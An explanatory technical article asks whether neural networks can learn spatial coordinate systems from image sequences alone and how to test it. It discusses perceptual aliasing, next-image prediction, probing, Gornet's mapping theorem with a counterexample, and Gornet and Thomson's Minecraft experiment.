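# Can a neural network learn a spatial coordinate system from image sequences alone, and how would one check?

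## What it means to learn coordinates from images

A neural network learns a spatial coordinate system from images when it trains only on pictures from a moving camera, without the camera's position, and develops an internal code that works as coordinates for the place. A coordinate system here is any code that gives each location its own value and nearby locations similar values, whatever its origin, axes or scale. Psychologists and roboticists both studied this problem long before anyone trained such networks.

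The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term cognitive map in 1948 for an animal's internal representation of a place's layout. His rats had learned to turn right at a maze crossing to reach food, and when they started from a different arm, they headed for the food instead of turning right again. In 1978 John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel located such maps in the hippocampus, a brain region that contains neurons called place cells. Each place cell fires when a rat is in one particular part of its surroundings. Neuroscientists later found grid cells nearby, which fire at regularly spaced points across the floor. Units in an artificial network that behave in these ways are called place-like and grid-like.

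Roboticists call their version of the task simultaneous localization and mapping, or SLAM. Hugh Durrant-Whyte and John Leonard coined the name in 1995, according to the *SLAM Handbook* (Carlone, Kim and colleagues). Engineers supply the geometry by hand. *Past, Present, and Future of Simultaneous Localization And Mapping* (Cadena, Carlone and colleagues, 2016) describes how one part of the program turns raw sensor data into measurements of landmarks, and another computes the camera path and landmark positions that make those measurements most probable. When the program detects that the robot has returned to an earlier place (a loop closure), it corrects the error that has built up since the robot was last there. A network that learns from images alone starts without the landmark detector, the camera model or the rules of geometry.

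### Five rooms in a ring

In *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding*, Gornet and Thomson (2023) built a corridor in the video game Minecraft. A simplified version has five rooms joined in a ring, with walls that are, going clockwise, red, green, red, blue and yellow. The agent gets one image per room, a plain coloured wall. The rooms are numbered 1 to 5 clockwise, starting from the red room that follows yellow, but the agent never receives these numbers.

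Suppose the agent sees red. Judging from the image alone, it could be in either room 1 or room 3. Any rule that assigns a room to each image must give the same answer for the same image, so it will be wrong in one of the two rooms, no matter how sharp the camera or how large the network. Rooms 1 and 3 are look-alike places, which are different locations that produce the same or nearly the same image. Researchers call this perceptual aliasing.

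A sequence of colours can tell the two red rooms apart. If the agent only walks clockwise, yellow followed by red means room 1, and green followed by red means room 3. Gornet (2027) describes this reasoning as pruning in the doctoral thesis *Predictive Coding for Cognitive Mapping*. The agent keeps every path that fits the colours so far and drops those that don't match the next one. If it sees red first, it could be in room 1 or room 3. If it then sees blue, only the path from room 3 to room 4 remains.

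If the agent can turn around at any time, it may take more images to determine which room it is in. After yellow, red, green, red, the agent has either gone on to room 3 or turned back to room 1. A blue or yellow image on the next step would show which, but another green image would leave both possible.

Image sequences carry information about layout because the agent passes through at most one doorway per step. Two images taken three steps apart must therefore come from rooms at most three doorways apart. Gornet calls time an implicit metric for this reason. Images taken many steps apart can still come from nearby rooms, or even the same one, since five clockwise steps bring the agent back to where it started.

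### From images to a latent state

At time t, the network has received images I₀, I₁, …, Iₜ and computes from them a vector of internal activations, z = f(I₀, …, Iₜ). This vector is the latent state, and the set of all such vectors is the latent space. If the network has learned coordinates, they are encoded in z.

The network is usually trained to predict the next image. A second part of the network, g, predicts that image from the latent state, g(z) ≈ Iₜ₊₁, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the prediction and the actual image. Some papers call this predictive coding. Gornet and Thomson give a reason to expect it to produce a map. To predict the next image, one can infer from the images which path the agent has taken, work out where it will go next, and then work out what it will see there. In the ring, an agent walking clockwise sees green next if it is in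 room 1 and blue next if it is in room 3, so a good predictor has to treat the two red rooms differently.

This makes a position code sufficient for prediction. The proofs in the next section address whether every good predictor must contain one, under stated conditions. For the clockwise walk, a table with five entries is enough to predict each next color: yellow-red gives green, red-green gives red, green-red gives blue, red-blue gives yellow, and blue-yellow gives red. Each entry corresponds to exactly one room, so the table identifies places, but it does not represent which rooms are close together.

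An autoencoder, the natural comparison, compresses an image into a latent state and then reconstructs that same image, without predicting the next one. If it works on single images, it receives identical input in the two red rooms, so it computes identical latent states for them no matter how long it is trained.

To find out what a latent state z contains, researchers usually freeze the network and train a probe, a small model that takes z as input and learns to output the agent's position. The probe learns from the true positions, which the network never had. Some of the probe's accuracy may therefore come from its own training, or from information already in the images, rather than from anything the network learned. Training the same kind of probe on a null model, such as the same network with random weights, shows how accurate it can be without a learned map.

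### What images leave undetermined

Image sequences alone do not determine where the origin lies, which way the axes point or how long a unit is. If a predictor g computes images from a latent state z, then for any invertible function h, replacing z with h(z) and g with g∘h⁻¹ changes neither the predicted images nor the training error. One network may number the five rooms clockwise from yellow and another anticlockwise from blue in steps of ten, and both can have the same next-image prediction error.

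The same algebra also allows h to be a scramble that sends neighbouring rooms to distant values, without changing the predictions. So if a trained network does keep neighbouring rooms close together, its architecture and training are the reason, and only experiments can show whether it does.

Scale is also undetermined for a physical reason. If every length in a building doubled and the camera moved twice as far, it would record the same pictures. *ORB-SLAM* (2015), which describes a widely used single-camera mapping system, lists seven ways in which such a map can drift: three translations, three rotations and one change of scale. If the lens is unknown, there can be more. *VGGT-SLAM* (Maggio, Lim and Carlone, 2025) restates a classical result that, with no assumptions about the scene or the camera's motion, uncalibrated images determine a scene only up to a transformation with 15 free parameters,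 which allows shear, stretch and perspective distortion. Knowing that certain lines in the scene are parallel or perpendicular removes the extra freedom but leaves translation, rotation and scale undetermined.

Some systems estimate distances in metres from a single camera. *Scalix* (Barbas Laina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one that takes its scale from a depth-estimation network trained on measurements in metres, so the unit comes from the training data. A probe's units also come from its training data, because its labels supply an origin, a pair of axes and a scale. If a probe's output places the agent four metres east of the door, the unit, the direction and the reference point all come from the labels.

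A network's map can therefore be expected to match the true coordinates only up to a shift, rotation and change of scale. To check the match, one uses these changes to align the map with the true coordinates as closely as possible, then measures the remaining error. Even this assumes that the images differ enough from place to place. A ring of ten rooms that repeats the five colours twice produces exactly the same sequences as the ring of five rooms, and so does an endless straight corridor that repeats the pattern. Gornet gives the example of a flat grid whose images repeat at a fixed interval in one direction. A network that predicts these images well will tend to represent the grid as a cylinder.

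### Four claims that evidence can support

"The network has learned a map" can mean several things, and they need different evidence. In rising order of ambition:

- A probe can read the agent's position out of the latent state.
- Distances and connections in the latent space match those of the place.
- The same place gets the same code, whichever route the agent took to reach it.
- The network relies on the code when it computes its predictions.

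A probe can read position from a network's vectors even if the distances between those vectors don't match the distances between places. If the five rooms have the vectors (1,0,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0,0) and so on, a probe will name the room without a mistake, yet every pair of rooms is √2 apart, whether or not a door joins them. If the vectors are instead equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1, adjacent rooms are about 1.18 apart and other pairs about 1.90, so adjacent rooms are closer together, as they should be in a ring.

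A code can also get local distances right and still fail to be a map. Suppose a network counts clockwise steps around a ring of five rooms. Successive rooms get successive values, and a probe flexible enough to take the remainder after division by five will recover the room every time. But room 1 gets a new code on each lap (0, 5, 10 and so on). Cadena and colleagues similarly describe a robot without loop closure as interpreting the world as an "infinite corridor". A test confined to short stretches of path will miss this failure because it doesn't check whether different routes to the same room produce the same code.

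The opposite fault is giving two places the same code. *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (2024) requires that each latent code in a correct map correspond to only one true location. The paper adds that training to predict one step ahead may not achieve this when two places have identical neighbours. For example, if the ring is repainted red, green, red, green, blue and the agent walks clockwise, green follows both red rooms, so a network that predicts only the next image can give them the same code. Two steps ahead, the agent sees red from one room and blue from the other, so training the network to predict that far encourages it to give the rooms different codes.

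The remaining requirement is that the network rely on the coordinates, which probing cannot establish. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes the information that can be decoded from a network's activations from the part that later computations use. It gives the example of human vision, where researchers can decode the category of an object a person is seeing from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it. *Use and usability* (2026) goes further, doubting that information should be called a "representation" if the rest of the system cannot access it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts three criteria from Harding that include a similar demand: the activations carry information about a property, removing that information harms performance,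 and the activations can misrepresent the property.

The remedy is to change the network's activations and see whether its predictions change. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes such a test on a network that had learned to predict moves in Othello. Researchers altered the activations that encoded who owned a particular tile, then compared the network's predicted moves before and after. In the ring, one could wait until a clockwise walker is in room 1, then set the part of the latent state that the probe reads as position to its value for room 3, leaving the rest unchanged. A network that relies on its coordinates should now predict blue instead of green. If it still predicts green, it is using other information. A grey blur would be weak evidence either way, because damaging almost any activations can spoil the predicted image.

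### Images alone, and images with a sense of movement

Many networks that learn maps receive a self-motion signal as well as images. This signal is information about the agent's own movement, such as its speed, its turning or the action it took, and it makes the problem much easier. In the earlier example, the walker has seen yellow, red, green, red and may have turned back. If the network also receives the action "turn back", the room must be number 1. Keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements is called path integration. In the ring, this means adding one for each clockwise step and subtracting one for each counterclockwise step.

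Adding up a perfect self-motion signal from a known start gives the position without any images. *Fast exploration and learning of latent graphs with aliased observations* (2023) makes this objection to a line of neural mapping work that trained with true positions or noiseless self-motion, which in effect gave the agent its exact location during training. Other set-ups provide less information but are still not purely visual. The model in *Space is a latent sequence* (Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2022) recovers the layout of rooms full of look-alike places with no location input and no assumption that space is Euclidean, but it does receive the agent's actions. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Self-motion as a structural prior for coherent and robust formation of cognitive maps*, use movement during training to constrain how latent states may change. Neither result shows whether images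 alone are enough, though both are relevant to how much a sense of movement adds.

Coordinates of a place also differ from movement since the start of a recording. Some networks output camera poses, the position and orientation from which each image was taken, measured relative to the first image. VGGT, which Maggio and colleagues build on, is one of these networks. If one walk starts in room 1 and another in the yellow room, and both go two steps clockwise, the two walkers have the same pose relative to their first images, but one is in the second red room and the other is in the green one. A code for place would have different values in those two rooms, and matching values when separate walks pass through the same room. A transfer test takes a latent pose inferred in one scene and checks that it produces the same camera movement in another. This tests the code for movement, and a network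 could pass it with no code for places at all.

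## What can be proved about recovering a place from image sequences

Proofs can establish what an agent can learn about a place from image sequences and what a perfect next-image predictor must represent. They depend on exact assumptions about how the agent moves, where it starts and which places look alike, and small changes to these assumptions change the conclusions a lot.

### Predicting the next image in three steps

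Gornet and Thomson begin with the definition of conditional probability:

P(Iₖ₊₁ | I₀, …, Iₖ) = P(I₀, …, Iₖ, Iₖ₊₁) / P(I₀, …, Iₖ)

This equation contains no positions. To bring them in, let sᵢ stand for the agent's position and orientation when it received image Iᵢ. The predictor never receives these values. Gornet and Thomson assume that the agent's next position and orientation depend only on its current ones, and that each image depends only on where the agent is and which way it faces. The numerator is then a sum over every path the agent could have taken, and each path contributes

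P(s₀, …, sₖ) · P(I₀, …, Iₖ | s₀, …, sₖ) · P(sₖ₊₁ | sₖ) · P(Iₖ₊₁ | sₖ₊₁).

By Bayes' rule, dividing the first two factors by P(I₀, …, Iₖ) gives the probability of the path given the images. The whole expression becomes

P(Iₖ₊₁ | I₀, …, Iₖ) = Σ P(s₀, …, sₖ | I₀, …, Iₖ) · P(sₖ₊₁ | sₖ) · P(Iₖ₊₁ | sₖ₊₁),

with an integral in place of the sum if the place is continuous. The three factors correspond to three steps: infer the path from the past images, move one step, and render the image there.

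In the five-room ring, suppose the agent goes clockwise with probability 0.8 and anticlockwise with probability 0.2 at each step, and has seen yellow, red, green, red. It is in room 3 with probability 0.8 and in room 1 with probability 0.2. From room 3 the next step leads to blue or back to green, and from room 1 it leads to green or back to yellow. The next room is therefore blue with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, green with probability 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, and yellow with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

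Gornet and Thomson conclude that an algorithm following this procedure would build an internal coordinate system, and that a network trained on images "must learn" one. The equation supports only the first conclusion. Positions appear in the formula because the derivation put them there. The scrambled codes and the never-resetting step count described earlier would give the same probabilities. A table of how often each colour followed each history of colours could even replace the hidden variable. With four colours there can be up to 4ᵏ histories of length k, so a limited network size favours a more compact solution. That makes coordinates plausible, but it doesn't prove that training will find them.

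The usual training objective, the squared difference between predicted and actual images, also differs slightly from the equation. Gornet derives it by replacing the sum over paths with a single guess about the agent's state. When the next room is uncertain, the output that minimises squared error is the average of the possible images, which in the example above would be a wall blended from 64% blue, 32% green and 4% yellow.

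### Why single images are not enough

Gornet and Thomson generalize the earlier point about the two red rooms with a short proof. Let f(x) be the image at place x, and suppose f(x₁) = f(x₂) = I for two different places. A decoder d that recovered every place from its image would have to satisfy d(I) = x₁ and d(I) = x₂. A function has only one output for each input, so no such decoder exists.

The same contradiction rules out a probe h on a single-image autoencoder with encoder enc, because h(enc(I)) is also a function of a single image.

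The proof shows that a network needs past images to map places with look-alike rooms. It doesn't show that the network needs to predict, although Gornet and Thomson present it as evidence for that. The proof wouldn't apply to an autoencoder that received several consecutive images and reconstructed all of them, because its inputs would differ between the two red rooms. An experiment would be needed to find out whether such an autoencoder would learn a map.

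*Identifiability Without Gaussianity* (2026) contains a similar result for models that predict directly in pixels. If two states produce the same image, no such model can linearly identify the true state. The paper also claims that no architecture can recover variables hidden from the observations unless the model has prior physical knowledge. This second claim is too strong if it includes variables that a single image leaves out but a sequence reveals, such as the room number in the ring.

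### The mapping theorem

Gornet's thesis tries to close the gap between "coordinates would work" and "coordinates are required". The argument starts from the limit that elapsed time puts on distance, which one can write as

d(sₜ, sₜ₊Δ) ≤ Δ,

where d counts the doorways on the shortest route and Δ is the number of steps. One walk gives only this upper limit, but across all possible walks the limit is exact, because the fastest walk between two rooms takes as many steps as there are doorways between them. A model that could tell which images came from the same room could therefore work out these distances from timing alone. The difficulty is telling which images came from the same room.

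The theorem treats the place as a graph, with rooms as points, doorways as the edges between them, and an image attached to each room. The model is a second graph with its own images. For each graph, one lists the image sequences from all allowed walks of some fixed length N. Both graphs must meet three conditions:

- **Complete coverage:** every room and every doorway lies on at least one allowed walk.
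- **Local unambiguity:** allowed walks that start in different rooms begin with different images, and the doorways out of any one room lead to rooms with different images.
- **Distinguishable futures:** no two rooms have the same set of image sequences that can follow.

If the two lists of sequences are identical, the theorem states that the graphs are isomorphic, meaning that one can pair their rooms one to one so that the doorways also match. The proof runs as follows:

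1. The first image identifies the starting room, and each later image identifies which doorway the agent took. Every sequence therefore belongs to exactly one walk in each graph.
2. Since the lists are identical, each walk in the place has a partner in the model with the same images.
3. To find the partner of a room, take any walk that visits it, say at step k, and choose the room that the partner walk visits at step k.
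4. Another walk through the same room must lead to the same partner. Gornet argues that both candidates have the same possible futures as the original room, so by the third condition they are one room.
5. Swapping the two graphs gives the reverse pairing. Each doorway lies on some walk, and the partner walk passes through the corresponding doorway.

Gornet connects these conditions to the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s. A deterministic finite automaton is a set of states with a rule for which state comes next after each symbol, and it accepts some strings of symbols and rejects others. Here the symbols are images and the strings are image sequences. The theorem groups together any two beginnings that allow the same continuations. If there are finitely many groups, they are the states of the smallest automaton for those strings, and any other automaton for those strings with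 equally few states differs only in the names of its states.

For an agent that walks only clockwise, "yellow, red" and "blue, yellow, red" belong in the same group, since both leave the agent in room 1, where the next color is green. "Green, red" belongs in a different group because the next color is blue. The groups therefore correspond to rooms, even though the theorem deals only with strings. Researchers have also used this idea to test trained models. Gornet concludes that a model that perfectly generates the sequences must contain the layout of the place.

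### A flat grid recovered as a cylinder

When two places lead to the same future observations, the smallest model merges them. Gornet's example is an endless flat grid whose colours repeat every w cells in the x direction, so the colour of cell (x, y) depends only on y and the remainder when x is divided by w.

When w = 4, cells (0, 0) and (4, 0) have the same colour, and the agent sees the same colours if it follows the same route from either cell. No future image can distinguish the two cells, so they belong to the same Myhill-Nerode group. The smallest model has only four columns, which form a cylinder because a step to the right from column 3 leads back to column 0. Cells (0, 0) and (3, 0) are three steps apart on the grid but one step apart on the cylinder.

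Any walk on the grid corresponds to a walk on the cylinder with the same colours, and once one chooses a starting cell, any walk on the cylinder corresponds to a walk on the grid. A better camera, a larger network or more training data would therefore not help tell the two apart. In the extreme case where every cell looks the same, the smallest model is a single point.

Walls can change this. Suppose the grid has twelve columns, numbered 0 to 11. An agent can take eleven steps to the right from column 0 but only seven from column 4. With four column colours, the order of the colours reveals the direction of travel, so this difference can show up in the image sequence. The two cells therefore have different futures, as long as the walks are long enough to reach the wall.

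Pujol (2026), in *Graph-based automata*, proves a general version of the merging result. One graph covers another if a map from the first onto the second matches each point's neighbours one to one with the neighbours of the point it maps to. Both graphs then produce the same set of colour sequences. Pujol puts the colours on the edges, but the argument also works for coloured rooms. The earlier ring of ten rooms covers the ring of five.

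Pujol also finds that when a walk can start anywhere and go either way along every edge, a given set of sequences has, in general, no unique smallest graph. The Myhill-Nerode guarantee of uniqueness applies to deterministic automata, where the starting point and the symbols together determine the path. In Gornet's theorem, the local unambiguity condition ensures that the path is determined in this way.

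### What happens to the two red rooms

Local unambiguity is a restrictive condition. If the agent can start in any room, every room must have a different image. The theorem then reduces to an easy case that Gornet proves first, in which each image identifies its room and one can pair the rooms by their images. The condition allows at most one of the rooms that share an image to be a starting point, although Gornet writes that two states can have the same observation as long as the sequences are unique.

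The five-room ring fails the condition if walks can start in both red rooms. It also fails if the agent can turn round, because the green room has a red room on each side. The theorem can therefore apply to the ring only if the agent moves in one direction and its walks can start in at most one of the red rooms.

Even then, the theorem as stated is false, because the walks have a fixed length. Suppose the agent always starts in the yellow room and goes clockwise until it has seen six images: yellow, red, green, red, blue, yellow. A straight corridor of six rooms with those colours in that order produces the same single sequence if the agent always walks from the first room to the last. Both places meet all three conditions, but one is a ring of five rooms and the other is a line of six, so they aren't isomorphic.

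The proof goes wrong at step 4. The walk visits the ring's yellow room at the first and sixth images. The partner walk is at one end of the corridor at the first image and at the other end at the sixth. These two corridor rooms have different futures, because five images follow the first visit and none follow the second. A larger N doesn't help, since one can always build a longer corridor. Gornet likens the place to "a minimal directed acyclic word graph", but a ring contains a loop, which an acyclic graph cannot have.

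The argument holds if walks can be any length. A long enough walk reaches the end of any finite corridor, but an agent can keep walking around a ring indefinitely. For an agent that starts in the yellow room and walks clockwise, the Myhill-Nerode theorem implies that the five-room ring is the unique smallest model.

Even if some starting places look alike, it may still be possible to recover the place by also using how often each sequence occurs. Gornet's theorem compares only which sequences are possible, but a network trained on next-image prediction is also fitted to their frequencies. In a related problem, which mathematicians call scenery reconstruction, someone walks at random through a coloured place, and one tries to recover the colouring from the colours they saw. *Scenery Reconstruction on Finite Abelian Groups* (Finucane, Tamuz and Yaari, 2011) studies this problem on rings with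 only two colours, where many rooms look alike.

A result by Howard applies to agents that move around a ring of rooms, at most one room at a time. If steps in the two directions are equally likely, the frequencies determine the colouring up to a rotation of the ring and a mirror image. If one direction is more likely, they also distinguish the colouring from its mirror image. The result assumes that one knows the number of rooms and the probability of each step.

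Frequencies can still fail to distinguish two environments when the agent moves in other ways. Finucane and colleagues give the example of two twelve-room rings, each with rooms of two colours. One ring alternates the colours, and the other has them in blocks of three. The agent jumps one or two rooms in either direction, with all four jumps equally likely. In both rings, half of the possible jumps from any room lead to each colour, so the agent sees a sequence like coin flips and cannot tell the rings apart.

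*Reconstructing a two-color scenery by observing it along a simple random walk* describes an algorithm for an endless line instead of a ring. The algorithm looks for stretches of the record in which the agent happened to walk straight from one point to another, because the colours in such a stretch give that piece of the line, forwards or backwards. It recovers longer and longer pieces this way, but recovers the whole line only in the limit of infinite time.

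Much less is known about planes. According to the survey *Random walk in random scenery*, the most notable result is a proof that reconstruction is possible on a two-dimensional grid with enough colours. The problem is hard because a random walk in two dimensions takes extremely long to return to places it has visited.

### Continuous places

Gornet's second chapter extends the theorem to continuous spaces with covering maps, the continuous counterpart of the graph covers above. A covering map sends one space onto another so that each small patch of the second space has separate, exact copies in the first. The standard example is p(t) = (cos 2πt, sin 2πt), which winds an endless line round a circle, so that t, t + 1 and t + 2 all map to the same point.

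Gornet takes the lower space to be the space of images, and p to be the map from each place to its image. If the starting place is known, a continuous path through the space of images matches exactly one path through places, so the stream of images determines the agent's route.

The theorem applies to a place and a latent space that both cover the same image space. If the same loops of images correspond to closed loops in both, then the two are homeomorphic, meaning that there is a continuous one-to-one matching between them with a continuous inverse. To find the latent counterpart of a point in the place, one walks there from the start, records the images, and follows the matching path through the latent space to its end. Going out by one route and back by another forms a loop. By assumption this loop also closes in the latent space, so both routes to the point end at the same latent point.

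The theorem depends heavily on its assumption about loops. A circular corridor and an endless straight one that repeats the same images cover the same circle of images and produce the same image streams. But walking the length of one lap returns the agent to its starting place only in the circular corridor. Gornet treats having the same loops as a restatement of "the observation sequences are the same", but these corridors are a counterexample. The theorem therefore assumes it is already known which repeated images are real returns to a place. Determining this is the loop-closure problem that a mapping robot has to solve.

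The two red rooms don't fit this version either. A covering map onto a connected space sends the same number of points to each point in that space, but the ring has two places with the red image and only one with the blue image.

A third version, in Gornet's chapter on dynamical systems, does handle them. It assumes that the agent's current state fixes its whole movement, past and future, and that no two states produce the same complete stream of images. If the place and the model are both compact (roughly, they don't go on forever) and produce the same streams, their states match continuously and so do their movements. An agent that circles the ring at constant speed can satisfy these assumptions if the colours blend gradually at the doorways, because the images that follow one red room differ from those that follow the other. However, the agent can't choose when to turn round, because its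 current state already fixes its movement.

### Connections, distances and movement

None of these theorems gives distances in metres. A graph isomorphism preserves which rooms have doorways between them, and therefore how many doorways separate any two rooms, but a long passage and a short one both count as a single edge. A homeomorphism preserves less, since it can stretch one part of a corridor and shrink another.

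The theorems also don't require nearby rooms to have nearby activation vectors. Five vectors equally far from one another, with the right rule for moving from each to the next, satisfy the theorems just as well as five points on a circle do.

Results that recover more geometry rely on stronger assumptions. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) considers a hidden state z that changes according to zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + Baₜ + noise, where aₜ is the agent's action, A and B are fixed matrices, and both the state and the noise are Gaussian. Under suitable conditions, training a model to predict its own next latent state can recover z up to a rotation, which preserves distances. However, the theory assumes that the model receives the actions as well as the observations, and that every observation contains the full state, so no two places can look the same.

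The idea that an agent could learn geometry from its own movements is much older. In an 1895 essay, Henri Poincaré argued that we tell a change of position from other changes because we can undo it by moving. If an object shifts to the left, we can restore the earlier view by turning our eyes or walking, but no movement restores the colour of an object that has changed from red to blue. Gornet and Thomson also credit Poincaré with the idea of building a map by joining together what an agent learns on local explorations.

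In 2003 David Philipona, Kevin O'Regan and Jean-Pierre Nadal turned Poincaré's argument into a procedure for a simulated organism that had no prior information about its body or surroundings. The organism could calculate the number of dimensions of the group of rigid movements by comparing how its sensations changed when it moved, when its surroundings moved and when both moved. In ordinary space this group has six dimensions, three for shifts and three for rotations.

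*Learning abstract perceptual notions* (2019) illustrates the reasoning with an agent that has a single light sensor. The agent can move the sensor and has an internal reading p of how far the sensor has moved, but isn't given the relation between p and position. It scans the scene and records the brightness at each p. After the whole agent shifts, it scans again and finds, for each p, the reading p′ that now gives the same brightness, which defines a function p′ = φ(p).

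Suppose the sensor's true position is p². A bright spot at position 4 then appears at p = 2. If the agent moves forward three units, the spot is at position 1 and appears at p′ = 1. A dark spot at position 4 in a different scene would also move from p = 2 to p′ = 1. The map φ from p to p′ depends only on the shift, not on the scene's brightness values, and this regularity gives the agent a notion of space.

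*Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants* (2018) states the principle generally, defining space as the constraints that every possible law linking movement to sensation must obey. Later work, including *Discovering space* (2018) and *Emergence of Spatial Coordinates via Exploration* (2020), continued in this direction. In all of this work the agent senses its own movement, so the results don't show that images alone would be enough.

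### From perfect predictors to trained networks

The mapping theorem requires exact predictions, but a trained network makes errors. Gornet's results do not guarantee that a network with small errors has a nearly correct map.

Even exact predictions wouldn't be enough, because the theorem also requires different codes in the model to have distinguishable futures. The step counter that never resets could predict every image in the ring, but its codes 0, 5 and 10 all stand for room 1 and have identical futures, so it doesn't meet this requirement. Next-image training doesn't force a network to merge such duplicate codes.

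*The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) makes the agent more realistic by limiting its memory and how far ahead it looks. Two histories count as equivalent if no agent within those limits could tell them apart by what it observes next. In the exact case, merging equivalent histories gives a model that reproduces the probability of everything such an agent could observe. That model may merge places that an agent with a longer memory would separate. The result describes what a limited agent needs to represent, not what a network will learn in training.

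Experiments show how far trained models can fall short of the theorems' assumptions. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three kinds of model that receive actions as well as observations, on simple simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. They compared the latent state each model predicted several steps ahead with the one it computed after receiving the real observations.

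Two of the three kinds of model earned high rewards even though their predictions were inaccurate after a few steps. On the cart task, the predictions of all three image-trained kinds drifted from the true motion within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. Probes could still read positions from the latent states in most conditions, with errors of 0–7% of a shuffled baseline. These are models of moving bodies, not places, but they show that a network can encode position well and still be bad at predicting how it will change.

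*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies the opposite case, in which networks predict almost perfectly. The networks learned to predict the next move of a walker that had to reach a set endpoint on a two-dimensional grid after 20 steps. Their inputs were moves (left, right, up or down), not images, so the task involves path integration. The best possible predictions of the walker's later moves depend only on its position and the number of steps taken, and they can be calculated exactly.

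They trained 36 transformers, networks that use attention to combine information from all earlier inputs. In the models they examined closely, the first attention layer averaged all past moves with nearly equal weight. The average of t moves is the walker's displacement divided by t, so this layer produced the coordinates x/t and y/t, along with a code for elapsed time, roughly log t. On held-out cases, these three numbers explained 84–99% of the variation in the layer's average activations for each position and time.

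The transformers also gave different coordinates to cells they didn't need to tell apart. In one version of the task, obstacles made the probabilities for the next move identical at three cells, yet each cell still got its own coordinates. However, a cell's code changes with time. A walker two cells to the right of the start has x/t = 1 after two steps, but x/t = 0.5 if it is there after four. One can recover the position by combining x/t with the time code.

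The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, which read the moves one at a time and update a running state. Most of them predicted about as well as the transformers, although the smallest did slightly worse when there were obstacles. Probes could read the same coordinates from all but the narrowest recurrent networks. However, these networks stored the coordinates differently from the transformers, mixed in with other information, and the coordinates explained only 48–79% of the variation in their hidden states. The paper attributes this difference to architecture, since both kinds of network learned the same predictions from the same data.

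## The Minecraft experiment: predicting the next image

Gornet and Thomson tested whether next-image prediction produces a map in a prominent study, posted as a preprint in 2023 and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 18 July 2024. They trained a network on images from walks through a Minecraft world, then looked for the agent's position in the network's latent state. Their university, Caltech, announced the result as the first demonstration of a neural network creating its own map. The 2022 model by Raju and colleagues had already learned the layout of rooms, but it was a hidden Markov model, not a neural network.

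The study gives good evidence that position is easier to read from a network that receives several past images than from one that receives a single image. It is much less clear whether the prediction task itself contributed.

### The world, the agent and the network

The world measures 40 by 65 blocks, the cubes that Minecraft worlds are made of. Gornet and Thomson call the length of a block a lattice unit. The world has a cave that serves as a landmark, a forest where many places look alike, and a river that the agent crosses by a bridge. A lake separates the forest into two parts, so two places among the trees can look very similar even though each is closer to the lake than to the other.

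The agent repeatedly picks a random destination and walks there by the most direct path, recording 20 images per second. The path-planning program needs the layout, but the network receives only the images, without positions, speeds or actions.

The network has three parts. The encoder, a standard 18-layer image-recognition design called ResNet-18, processes each image separately. An attention module then combines the codes of successive images into the latent state, using eight heads that each learn their own weighting of the past images. A decoder that mirrors the encoder predicts the next image from the latent state. Shortcut connections also carry encoded features straight to the decoder, so a sharp prediction may include details that did not come through the latent state.

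Gornet and Thomson trained the network on 82,630 samples for 200 passes, after which its predictions had a mean squared error of 0.094. A single-image autoencoder of similar design, trained on the same number of samples, had an error of 0.039. The autoencoder's lower error is expected, since it only has to copy an image, not predict the next one.

### How closely a probe can locate the agent

The probe was another neural network. Its position estimates were off by 5.04 blocks on average, and more than 80% of the errors were under 7.3 blocks. For comparison, Gornet and Thomson added random noise to the true positions. Noise with a standard deviation of 4 blocks gave almost the same errors, with an average of 4.98 blocks and 80% under 7.12.

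A simpler baseline is to always guess the centre of the world. If the agent spent equal time everywhere, this guess would be off by about 20.4 blocks on average, roughly four times the probe's error. The actual error is probably a little lower, because direct paths between random points cross the middle of a world more often than its edges.

Gornet and Thomson give no average error for the autoencoder, but they report that more than 80% of its errors were below 13.1 blocks. The comparable figure for the predictor is 7.3 blocks, not its average of 5.04, and the figure for guessing the centre is about 28.5. Most of the improvement over guessing therefore comes from single images, which lower the figure from 28.5 to 13.1. The predictor's latent state lowers it further, to 7.3.

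In the later doctoral thesis, Gornet writes that more than 80% of the autoencoder's errors *exceed* 13.1 blocks. This is probably a slip, because Gornet otherwise repeats the preprint's numbers and compares 13.1 blocks with 7.3 blocks, the value below which 80% of the predictor's errors fall.

### Distances in the latent space

To find out whether the latent space also reflects distances, Gornet and Thomson took pairs of moments from the same walk, no more than 100 images apart. For each pair they compared the distance between the two latent states, z and z′, with the distance between the two positions, x and x′. They fitted the curve

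‖z − z′‖ = α log ‖x − x′‖ + β,

where α and β are constants. The correlation was 0.827.

Because the curve is logarithmic, moving from 1 block apart to 2 changes the latent distance as much as moving from 20 blocks apart to 40. The latent space therefore separates nearby places well but squeezes distant ones together. It matches the floor plan less closely than a copy that was only shifted, rotated and rescaled.

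They also calculated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero if the two are unrelated. Latent distance carried 0.627 bits of information about real distance in the predictor and 0.227 bits in the autoencoder. True positions with noise of 2 blocks gave 0.911 bits, so the predictor fell well short of fairly accurate coordinates.

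At 20 images per second, 100 images cover five seconds of walking, so the result concerns short stretches of a path. Latent states a few images apart also share much of their input, which would tend to make them similar anyway. The result does not show that the network gives a place the same code when the agent returns by another route.

### Two identical red rooms

Places in the outdoor world may look similar but are seldom identical. The five-room corridor is a stricter test because it has two identical red rooms. Gornet and Thomson trained a new predictor and a new autoencoder there.

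The probe's average error was 0.071 blocks for the predictor and 5.004 for the autoencoder. With the autoencoder, the probe placed images from the left red room in the right one. With the predictor it located the agent accurately in both, and the latent states for the two rooms were clearly separate. (The preprint's wording seems to attach the 5.004 to the yellow and blue rooms, where the autoencoder did well, but as a counterpart to 0.071 it must be the average for the corridor.)

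In the distance comparison, the correlation was 0.827 for the predictor and 0.288 for the autoencoder. The fitted curve therefore explains about 68% of the variation in the predictor's latent distances (the correlation squared), but only 8% in the autoencoder's.

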